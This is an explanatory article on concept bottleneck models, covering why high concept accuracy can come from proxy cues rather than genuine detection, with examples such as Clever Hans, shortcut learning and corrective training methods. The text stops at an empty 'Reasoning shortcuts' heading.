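# What High Concept Accuracy Shows in Interpretable-by-Design Models

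## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does concept accuracy count?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts an answer in two stages. The first stage predicts a set of concepts, which are properties of the input that people have names for, such as "red wing" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" in an x-ray of a knee. The second stage uses only those concept predictions to predict the answer, such as the bird's species or the severity of arthritis in the knee.

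*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and current form. Systems for recognising faces and animals had used concepts in this way about a decade earlier, but then lost ground to end-to-end neural networks, which learn to predict the answer directly from pixels. Koh and colleagues showed that predicting concepts first need not make a model much less accurate. Their CBMs named the wrong species for 20% to 24% of bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for a similar end-to-end network. On knee x-rays, the CBMs did slightly better than the end-to-end network.

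In return, people get a middle layer they can read and change. A radiologist can check whether the model predicted a narrowed joint space, correct the prediction if it is wrong, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers call such models interpretable by design, in contrast to methods that try to explain an ordinary network after it is trained. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) lists three aims of the design: a user should be able to see which concepts matter for the answer, the concepts alone should be enough to predict it, and replacing wrong concept values with true ones should improve it.

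### The two stages

Let *x* be a photograph. The concept predictor *g* maps *x* to *k* scores, one per concept, and the label predictor *f* maps those scores to a label:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Suppose the photograph shows a red-winged blackbird, a black bird with a red patch on each wing, and the model has only two concepts, "red wing" and "black belly". (The numbers here are invented.) The concept predictor outputs 0.9 for each. The label predictor then computes a total for each candidate species. The total for the red-winged blackbird is 4 × "red wing" + 2 × "black belly" = 5.4. The total for Brewer's blackbird, which has no red, is 4 × "black belly" = 3.6. The model therefore predicts "red-winged blackbird", and anyone can see that the red wing contributed 3.6 of the 5.4 points.

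The *k* scores are called a bottleneck because *f* has no access to the photograph, so any information the model uses to choose a species must pass through them. Koh and colleagues built such a model by taking a standard image network, resizing one of its layers to *k* neurons, and adding a training penalty that pushes each neuron to represent one concept. For birds, the label predictor was a single layer of weights, as in the example. The training images need both concept and species labels, but the trained model can be used on new images without any labels.

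### Three ways to train it

Training adjusts *g* and *f* to reduce two kinds of error. The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from an image's true concept labels, *c*, and the label loss L_Y measures how far the predicted species is from the image's true species, *y*. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, each of which sums these losses over the training images.

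| Regime | Quantity that *g* minimises | Quantity that *f* minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | L_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*) |
| Sequential | L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), with *g* already fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use. Sequential training lets *f* adapt to *g*'s mistakes. In joint training, the species error also flows back into *g* and can change the concept scores. The number λ sets how much weight the concept error gets relative to the species error. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training without concept supervision, and as λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for x-rays and λ = 0.01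 for birds.

In every training regime, the concept loss compares a score with a label and has no term for which part of the photograph produced the score.

### What passes through the bottleneck

CBMs pass concept scores to the label predictor in different forms. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) distinguish hard from soft models in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A hard CBM rounds each concept probability to 0 or 1 before passing it on, while a soft CBM passes on the probability itself, such as 0.83. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models passed on logits, the raw scores that the network converts to probabilities.

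A later variant replaces the single number with a vector. In the concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors for each concept *i*, one for the case where the concept is present (*v*⁺) and one for the case where it is absent (*v*⁻). It also computes a probability *p* that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

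*v* = *p* · *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) · *v*⁻

For bird photographs, each concept's vector had 16 entries, so the 112 concepts became 1,792 numbers. The user sees the 112 probabilities, and concept accuracy measures only those, but the label predictor uses the vectors. Soft scores and vectors can both leak, meaning they carry information beyond the concept they are named for. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the hard variant to 2022 work on this problem by Havasi and colleagues.

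### What an intervention does

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one that a person supplies, then recomputes the label without running *g* again. Suppose a second photograph shows a red-winged blackbird with its wing in shadow, and the model outputs 0.2 for "red wing" and 0.9 for "black belly". The totals are now 2.6 for the red-winged blackbird and 3.6 for Brewer's blackbird, so the model gives the wrong species. A birdwatcher who can make out the red patch sets "red wing" to 1. This raises the red-winged blackbird's total to 5.8 and leaves the total for Brewer's blackbird at 3.6, so the model now gives the correct species.

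A logit has no natural value for "certainly present", so to intervene on one, Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its training values, or to the 5th percentile for "absent". They also changed related concepts together, since a person looking at a wing reports its colour once rather than answering a yes-or-no question for each colour. In a CEM, an intervention sets *p* to 1 or 0, which replaces the mixture with one of the two pure vectors. In their experiments, Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the dataset's concept labels rather than having people make them.

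### The standard test set

Most of the evidence about CBMs on photographs comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, collected from Flickr (Wah, Branson and colleagues, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk answered 28 questions about each bird, such as the colour of its belly, for which they had 15 choices. The possible answers make up 312 yes-or-no attributes. Other workers marked the position of 15 body parts, which later let researchers check where in a picture a concept score comes from.

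CBM papers rarely use these labels in their original form. Each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues found the labels noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wing", all of them get that label. The researchers then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote, which left 112. Most later work on CUB uses this version.

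The vote turns image-level labels, recorded separately for each photograph, into class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. If "red wing" wins the vote for a species, it is labeled "present" even in a photograph where a branch hides the wing. Koh and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions, along with species whose sexes or age groups look different, but judged the approximation mostly true. For knee x-rays, they had image-level labels from radiologists.

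### Counting matches

Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that match the concept labels on images the model did not see in training. Researchers usually round each score to "present" or "absent", count the matches and divide by *N* × *k*, the total number of predictions for *N* test images and *k* concepts. On CUB, Koh and colleagues reported concept errors between 3.1% and 3.4%, or a concept accuracy of about 97%.

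That figure should be compared with a baseline. If a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 images, a model that outputs "absent" for every image has 90% accuracy without ever finding the concept. If the concept is present in only 10 images, the same model reaches 99%. CUB is close to the first case, since Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9. Always answering "absent" would therefore score roughly 90% there. Their model's 97% is a smaller achievement than the number alone suggests, but still a real one, because the model avoids about two thirds of the errors that always answering "absent" would produce.

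Comparing accuracy with the base rate can also hide a model's success. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a CBM to grade pain in sheep from facial signs such as ear position. Its concept accuracy was 80.1%, below the 86.9% that a model would get by always naming the most common state. But that model would miss all the rare states that indicate pain, which are the ones a farmer needs to know about. The CBM recovered these states at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates.

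The usual correction is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Giving every image the same score yields an AUC of 0.5, however rare the concept, and a perfect ranking yields 1. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) chose AUC in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* because they considered accuracy unsuitable for rare concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives the average AUC over all concepts and over the worst 10% of them, so that a good overall average doesn't hide a few failures.

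A model can have high concept accuracy but a low AUC. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a CBM and a CEM on CUB's image-level labels. Both had a concept accuracy of about 80%, but their AUCs were 0.64 and 0.67, closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1).

AUC can also be misleading when concepts are very rare. Suppose 10 images out of 10,000 contain a concept, and a predictor flags those 10 along with 90 others. Although 90% of its flags are wrong, its AUC is above 0.99 because 90 mistakes are few among the 9,990 images without the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports the same problem in the neighbouring field of labelling individual neurons, where both accuracy and AUC failed to distinguish the right concept from one that was much too general when concepts were rare. The F1 score,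 which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found, passed that test. For the predictor above, it is 0.18.

### Detection

All these measures compare scores with labels on a given collection of images, so they share a limitation that no choice of measure can remove. Red-winged blackbirds live in marshes, so photographs of them tend to have reeds in the background. Suppose 1,000 test photographs divide as follows (again, the numbers are invented).

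| | Reeds in the picture | No reeds |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 95 | 5 |
| No red wing | 9 | 891 |

A predictor that outputs "red wing" whenever there are reeds, and ignores the bird, is right on 95 + 891 = 986 photographs. Its accuracy is 98.6%, its AUC 0.97 and its F1 score 0.93. A second predictor responds to the colour of the wing but makes a mistake on 3% of photographs with a red wing and 3% of those without, perhaps because of poor light. Its accuracy is 97%, lower than the reed predictor's, and its AUC is the same, 0.97.

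Reeds are a proxy cue, a feature that is not the concept but usually occurs with it in the data. To tell a wing detector from a reed detector, we have to vary the wing and the reeds separately. Let *s*(*w*, *r*) be the "red wing" score, where *w* is 1 if the wing is red and *r* is 1 if there are reeds. The two detectors agree on (1, 1) and (0, 0), which make up almost the entire test set. They disagree on (1, 0), such as a red-winged bird on a lawn, and on (0, 1), such as some other bird in a marsh, but only 14 of the 1,000 photographs are of those two kinds.

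A predictor genuinely detects a concept if it meets two conditions. First, its score changes when the concept changes and the cues stay the same, so *s*(1, *r*) is well above *s*(0, *r*) with or without reeds. Second, its score stays about the same when only the cues change, so *s*(*w*, 1) is about equal to *s*(*w*, 0) for either kind of wing. A predictor can meet one condition and fail the other. For instance, one that responds to both red wings and reeds meets only the first. Both conditions allow for degrees, so the second predictor above still counts as detecting red wings, though it makes errors.

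Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* that if a model computes its "Red Fruit" score from the presence of a fruit bowl, users cannot explain the model's answer by saying that it found red fruit. That explanation would be false even if the score were right on nearly every picture in the test set.

Koh and colleagues wrote that interventions are valid to the extent that predicted concepts align with true ones, and proposed estimating this alignment by concept accuracy on held-out data. A model with perfect accuracy "across all possible inputs" would be aligned. But a held-out set is a sample, normally drawn from the same source as the training images, and they concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed sample. Concept accuracy remains standard evidence.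 *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists it among the three measures researchers commonly use to judge these models, along with the accuracy of the final answer and the response to interventions.

A CBM is meant to let a person read and correct its concepts. Both uses assume that the score called "red wing" depends on the wing. The question is how far high concept accuracy supports that assumption, and what other evidence is needed.

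## What did Clever Hans and the demand for right reasons establish?

Psychologists encountered this problem with a horse long before anyone built a concept model. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited his horse Clever Hans in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right about sums, dates and written words. In September 1904, a commission that included a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers found no trickery, but this finding didn't explain how Hans arrived at the answers.

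### Testing the horse

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated further and reported the results in *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907. He tested Hans on the same kinds of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. To test addition when no questioner knew the answer, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

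| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner. To test whether he got it by sight, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Because he wore the blinders in both cases, discomfort from them could not explain the failures.

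Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled people. Hans strained to look around the blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen anyone. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right, against 24% of the trials in which he certainly saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans saw nothing, so Hans seemed to be right about half the time without seeing anyone. This looked like proof that he needed no visual signal.

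Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. A questioner would bend forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerk his head up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 + 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

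### Making the explanations disagree

One hypothesis is that Hans calculates, and another is that he watches the questioner's head. Both predict a correct answer when the questioner knows the answer and stands in view. If each gives a correct answer a probability of 95%, then by Bayes' rule a correct answer multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so even a thousand correct answers would leave the odds unchanged.

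Now suppose the questioner does not know the answer. A calculating horse should still be right 95% of the time, but a horse that watches heads might be right only 10% of the time, by luck. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds in favour of calculation by 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. Two wrong answers are stronger evidence than the thousand right ones. (These probabilities are invented, but Pfungst's results show a gap of about this size.)

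The thousand right answers were still evidence of something, since they ruled out guessing. High concept accuracy is evidence of the same limited kind.

Pfungst used two kinds of test in which his two hypotheses predicted different results. In one, he removed the cue by hiding the questioner or keeping him ignorant of the answer. In the other, he made the cue point to a wrong answer, as when Hans tapped 14. Hans could fail the first kind for other reasons, such as being upset, so it needs a control like the trials in which he wore blinders but could still see the questioner. A failure in the second kind is harder to explain away because the cue hypothesis predicts which wrong answer Hans will give. In the "red wing" example, putting the red-winged bird on a lawn removes the cue, and putting the other bird in a marsh makes the cue point to the wrong answer.

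### A source tag on horse photographs

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the horse's name for models that get right answers from unintended cues. The best-known example, which also involves horses, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. In that paper, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier. Both had excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs.

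The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output score among the pixels of an image so that the shares add up to the score. A heat map of these shares shows which parts of the image contributed most. For the deep network, the horse and its rider contributed most. For the Fisher vector classifier, it was often the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images carried a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that the tags appeared mainly on horse images.

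The researchers tested the hypothesis suggested by the heat map much as Pfungst had tested his. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Since most horse photographs had no tag, the classifier must also have used other evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heat maps by similarity and found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A single accuracy figure averages over the results of all four strategies.

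A model that passes a test for one cue may still rely on another. The deep network passed the tag test but had learned a different shortcut. Its preprocessing padded pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heat maps by hand, and found it only through the automatic grouping.

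### Shortcuts and ordinary test sets

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails under more challenging conditions. Their simplest example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or judging by position. The network learned to judge by position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons.

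All three rules do well on an ordinary held-out test set, which statisticians call independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) because it shares the training data's coincidences. Telling the rules apart requires out-of-distribution data, such as pictures in which position no longer goes with shape. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend conflict tests. In one such test, standard networks of the time classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

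"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" adapted Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to machine learning. Under this rule, researchers shouldn't credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut could explain its results. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but it doesn't establish that any particular model uses a shortcut.

### Larger and pretrained models

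Geirhos and colleagues doubted that a large and varied dataset would contain enough exceptions to break such coincidences, and later studies of pretrained models support them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined networks that learn general-purpose image features without class labels, for instance by matching pictures to their captions. Other researchers then build classifiers on these features.

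One such network was PubMedCLIP, trained on medical images and captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate on chest x-rays. Of the 70 test images without COVID-19, 45 came from one source and 25 from another. The classifier made no mistakes on images from the first source but gave false positives on 40% of those from the second. Heat maps suggested that these errors occurred because the network treated x-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar based on their similar written annotations.

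Kauffmann and colleagues also changed a cue directly. A classifier built on CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text from the internet, distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When they added a logo to every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. They then removed the internal features that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. That is good evidence that text caused the extra errors. But the drop was modest, so the model must have got most of its accuracy from something other than the logo.

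The failures can be larger when nobody knows which cue matters. In another experiment, a simple system for spotting manufacturing defects missed 4% of them. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, it missed 26%, because it had relied on fine pixel noise that the better method smoothed out.

A concept predictor built on pretrained features can inherit such flaws. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) says that foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) are still vulnerable to these flaws.

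Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for the problem in recordings used to train medical classifiers. They removed the speech and trained classifiers on what remained. Using features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, the classifiers detected dysarthria, a speech disorder, slightly better from the silent parts (an F1 score of 0.90) than from full recordings (0.87). For depression, the two scores were equal. For Parkinson's disease, full recordings worked better in both datasets, scoring 0.75 against 0.65 in one and 0.74 against 0.46 in the other.

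Pfungst used blinders to test the same horse with and without the cue, while Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier for each condition. Their result shows that the silence contains enough information to predict the diagnosis, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings uses that information. Even so, it makes high accuracy a poor reason to believe that such a classifier has learned about speech.

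### Training for the right reasons

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a training method to steer a model that has learned the wrong rule towards a better one. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if its rules also generalise well and agree with what experts know. One of their examples is an earlier model for pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of being readmitted to hospital. This was true in the data because patients with asthma had received better care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

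In their method, a person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. For an image with pixels *x*ᵢ, the loss is

−Σₖ *y*ₖ log *ŷ*ₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. It compares the predicted probability *ŷ*ₖ of each class with the true label *y*ₖ, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, *A*ᵢ is 1 if the person marked pixel *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called an input gradient, measures how much the log probabilities change when that pixel changes slightly. The second term therefore grows when the model responds to marked pixels, while unmarked pixels add nothing to it. The third term penalizes large weights θⱼ. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two added penalties.

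Ross and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of each picture. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network achieved on digits without squares.

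The method has limits. An input gradient describes only small changes to a pixel, and can be close to zero even where a large change would alter the answer. The method also needs someone who knows which pixels to mark. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, penalising each for using the pixels that mattered most to the earlier ones, and asking an expert to choose among them.

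Ordinary validation data cannot show how strong the penalty should be either, because a model that uses the cue does well on it. Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had the same problem when they compared newer correction methods on small datasets with strong coincidences. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. But most of the methods needed labels saying which images contained the cue, and the validation sets had too few exceptions to show reliably which corrected model was best.

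### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

Marking pixels works for a grey square in a corner, but it fails if the cue and the real evidence occupy the same pixels. To study this, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built the CLEVR-Hans dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In the three-class version, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation images but has a random colour in the test images. The second class has a similar coincidence in a sphere's material, and the third has none. The seven-class version has more rules, and four of its classes have coincidences.

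The researchers compared an end-to-end network with a two-stage model. The first stage lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second predicts the class from that list, much as a CBM's label predictor uses concept scores. The researchers then retrained both models with feedback from a simulated user. The end-to-end network received outlines of the relevant objects, and training pushed its heat maps towards them. The two-stage model received the properties that define each class.

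| Model | Three classes: validation | Three classes: test | Seven classes: validation | Seven classes: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| End-to-end, pixel feedback | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Two-stage | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Two-stage, concept feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Every model did well on the validation images, which contained the same coincidental patterns as the training images, and worse on the test images, which did not. Even though the two-stage model used named properties, it too relied on grey until the feedback corrected it.

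With three classes, pixel feedback made the heat maps highlight the right objects but barely changed test accuracy. The area inside the cube's outline contains both its shape and its colour, so a network that uses only that area can still classify the cube by its grey colour. In the two-stage model, shape and colour are separate entries, so a user can rule out one and keep the other. With seven classes, pixel feedback improved accuracy, but not to the level of the two-stage model without any feedback.

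The simulated user in these experiments knew the complete rule for every class, which few real users would. Stammer and colleagues also tried a single instruction, never to use the colour grey, and enforced it with Ross and colleagues' penalty applied to the list of properties. Test accuracy rose from 53.0% to 83.5% on the first class, but only from 81.7% to 83.3% over all three. As the classes were of equal size, accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 percentage points on average, so ruling out one wrong reason did not ensure that the model found the right ones.

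### One step earlier

In this experiment, the feedback corrected how the second stage used the properties. Stammer and colleagues had trained the first stage on the original CLEVR images, which lacked the added coincidences, and assumed it was nearly perfect. A CBM's user can similarly check the label predictor's weights to see whether the label depends on sensible concepts. This check does not cover the concept predictor, which can also learn to rely on coincidences in the training images.

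Suppose the first stage learned the word "cube" from images in which every cube was grey and nothing else was. It might then give a high "cube" score to any grey object. The second stage could apply the correct rule for the first class, a large cube and a large cylinder, and give the colour entry no weight. A user who forbade the use of colour would find nothing to correct, but colour would still affect the answer through the "cube" score.

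The standard for a right reason is also stricter at this earlier step. Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder", and the right reasons for a species label are debatable because a birdwatcher might well use a reed bed as evidence that a bird is a red-winged blackbird. But the name "red wing" refers to the wing, so a score computed from the reeds is mislabelled even if it helps to identify the species.

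The concept list shows only the score, not whether the concept predictor based it on the wing or the reeds. Finding out requires testing the predictor as Pfungst tested the horse, by removing the cue or making it point to the wrong answer.

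## How can a predictor name a concept correctly without detecting it?

Training adjusts a concept predictor until its scores match the concept labels, and many different features of a photograph may match them. For one concept in one photograph, the usual concept loss is

L_C(*p*, *c*) = −*c* log *p* − (1 − *c*) log(1 − *p*)

where *c* is the label (1 for present, 0 for absent) and *p* is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The photograph affects the loss only through *p*. If two predictors output the same probabilities on every training image, they have the same loss, even if one computes them from the wing and the other from the reeds.

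The same is true of each training step. Suppose the predictor's last layer adds up features that earlier layers have extracted, and that one feature, *z*, is +1 when the picture contains reeds and −1 when it doesn't. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weight on *z* in proportion to the average of (*c* − *p*) · *z* over the training images. If reeds tend to appear in images where the "red wing" probability is still too low, their weight goes up. The weight on a feature that responds to red feathers changes by the same formula, which doesn't take into account whether a feature is part of the bird.

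Training on concept labels therefore doesn't prevent the problem. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example in which wings always appear against a blue background, so a "wings" detector may use the background as evidence. In joint training with a small λ, a concept score can also encode whatever helps predict the task label. Because CUB's concept labels are assigned by class, the detector could even use the species itself as a proxy.

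### A proxy that beats a detector

Suppose half of a collection's photographs show a red wing. Reeds appear in 95% of the photographs with a red wing and in 5% of those without one. One predictor detects only reeds. Another responds only to the colour of the wing, but makes random errors on 6% of photographs. On 1,000 test photographs, we would expect these numbers of correct answers (all the numbers are invented).

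| Predictor | Reeds and wing agree (950 photographs) | Reeds and wing disagree (50 photographs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeds only | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Wing only | 893 | 47 | 94% |

Anyone who chooses the more accurate model will choose the one that relies on the reeds and ignores the bird. If each predictor outputs probabilities that match its own error rate, that model also has the lower average concept loss, at 0.199 compared with 0.227 for the model that uses the wing.

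The reed predictor ignores the wing, but this shows only in the 50 photographs in the third column, which are too small a share of the test set to affect its accuracy much. Reporting accuracy separately for those 50 photographs and for the rest exposes the problem. The wing predictor scores 94% on both groups, while the reed predictor scores 0% on the 50 and 100% on the rest.

This check requires someone to think of reeds and record where they appear. It takes less work when the suspected cue is another concept in the dataset, because the labels already exist. But the check is sensitive to labeling mistakes. Suppose 2% of the "red wing" labels are wrong. About 19 photographs in which reeds and wing really agree will then seem to disagree, and one in which they really disagree will seem to agree, so the smaller group grows from 50 to 68. The wing predictor matches the label on only about 47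 of these, or 69%, although the predictor itself has not changed. A modest score in the smaller group may therefore be due to bad labels, a bad predictor, or both.

A network that has learned both features doesn't have to choose between them. If their errors are independent, it minimises the loss by using both, with a weight of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 on the reeds and log(0.94/0.06) = 2.75 on the wing. It then outputs these probabilities for "red wing":

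| | Reeds | No reeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wing looks red | 0.997 | 0.45 |
| Wing does not look red | 0.55 | 0.003 |

The average loss falls to 0.092, less than half that of either feature alone. But reeds carry slightly more weight, so once the scores are rounded, this predictor gives the same answers as the reed predictor on every photograph and also gets 0 of the 50 right. Changing the wing still changes its score a lot, though someone who saw only the rounded answers might conclude that it ignores the wing. It falls short of detection because it also responds to reeds.

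### Accuracy as a likelihood ratio

High accuracy favours detection only to the extent that a predictor relying on a proxy would be unlikely to reach it. As in the calculation for Clever Hans, it multiplies the odds of detection by a likelihood ratio:

P(high accuracy | detects the concept) / P(high accuracy | reads a proxy)

For a concept predictor, this ratio depends on the dataset. Suppose a genuine detector would have a 90% chance of reaching 95% accuracy. If the photographs contain a cue as good as the reeds, a proxy reader might have the same chance. The ratio is then 1, and even odds stay even. If the researchers had placed the birds on random backgrounds, a proxy reader might have only a 1% chance of reaching 95%. The ratio would then be 90, and the same reported accuracy would turn even odds into a 99% probability of detection.

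One way to estimate the denominator is to train a predictor on the cues alone and measure its accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes a related comparison for linear probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a concept is present from a network's internal activations. The paper compares each ordinary probe with a deliberately misaligned one, trained to detect features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it. It finds that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

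A predictor can also be too accurate for a particular proxy to explain. If reeds match the label on 950 of 1,000 photographs and a predictor is right on 990, it must be right on at least 40 of the 50 where reeds do not match the label, so it cannot be using reeds alone. But it may be combining several cues. A majority vote of three cues that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, is right 99.3% of the time.

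### Predicting a concept from other concepts

The most obvious extra cues are the other concepts on the list. Raman and colleagues give a theorem about how well one concept can be predicted from others. They also ran experiments on whether trained models use irrelevant parts of an image.

Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and consider another concept, *j*. A known concept *i* provides a cue if concept *j* usually has the value *q* whenever concept *i* has the value *r*. For instance, "red wing" might usually be present when "black belly" is present. The theorem uses three quantities:

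- α is an upper limit on how often a cue is wrong when it applies, so P(*c*ⱼ = *q* | *c*ᵢ = *r*) ≥ 1 − α.
- β is a lower limit on how often each cue applies, so P(*c*ᵢ = *r*) ≥ β.
- *s* is the number of cues that meet both limits.

According to Theorem 6.1, there is then a predictor for concept *j* that uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

The proof constructs this predictor, which goes through the cues in order and outputs the value indicated by the first one that applies. If none applies, it guesses "absent". Cases where a cue applies but indicates the wrong value add at most α to the error rate, and cases where no cue applies add at most (1 − β)ˢ. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and *s* = 10, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.02 + 0.028 = 0.048. The predictor would therefore name the wing's colour correctly on at least 95% of photographs without ever using the wing.

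However, the proof has a gap. It multiplies (1 − β) by itself *s* times, which assumes that the cues apply independently of one another, and the theorem doesn't state this assumption. The proof also assumes that a cue remains as reliable when the earlier cues don't apply. Without these assumptions, the bound can fail. Suppose the ten cues are copies of each other, so they all apply to the same 30% of photographs, and concept *j* is equally likely to be present or absent in the other 70%. The best possible error is then 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.356, far above the bound of 0.048.

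Adding the two assumptions makes the bound correct but, at these values, trivial. All ten cues must suggest the same value for concept *j*. If two independent cues suggested opposite values, both would apply on at least 9% of photographs, and one of them would be wrong on each of those photographs, much more often than α allows. Concept *j* must therefore have that one value on at least 95% of photographs, and a predictor that always outputs it meets the bound without using any cues.

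The idea behind the theorem also applies in other cases, such as when cues exclude each other. For example, four belly colours might each appear on 24% of photographs, never together. Two colours indicate a red wing and two indicate its absence, each with 2% exceptions. One of the four colours appears on 96% of photographs, so a predictor that uses only belly colour has an error of at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 ≈ 0.059. Its accuracy is at least 94%, far better than a constant guess, since the red wing is present on about half of the photographs. The argument shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it.

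### Reasoning shortcuts

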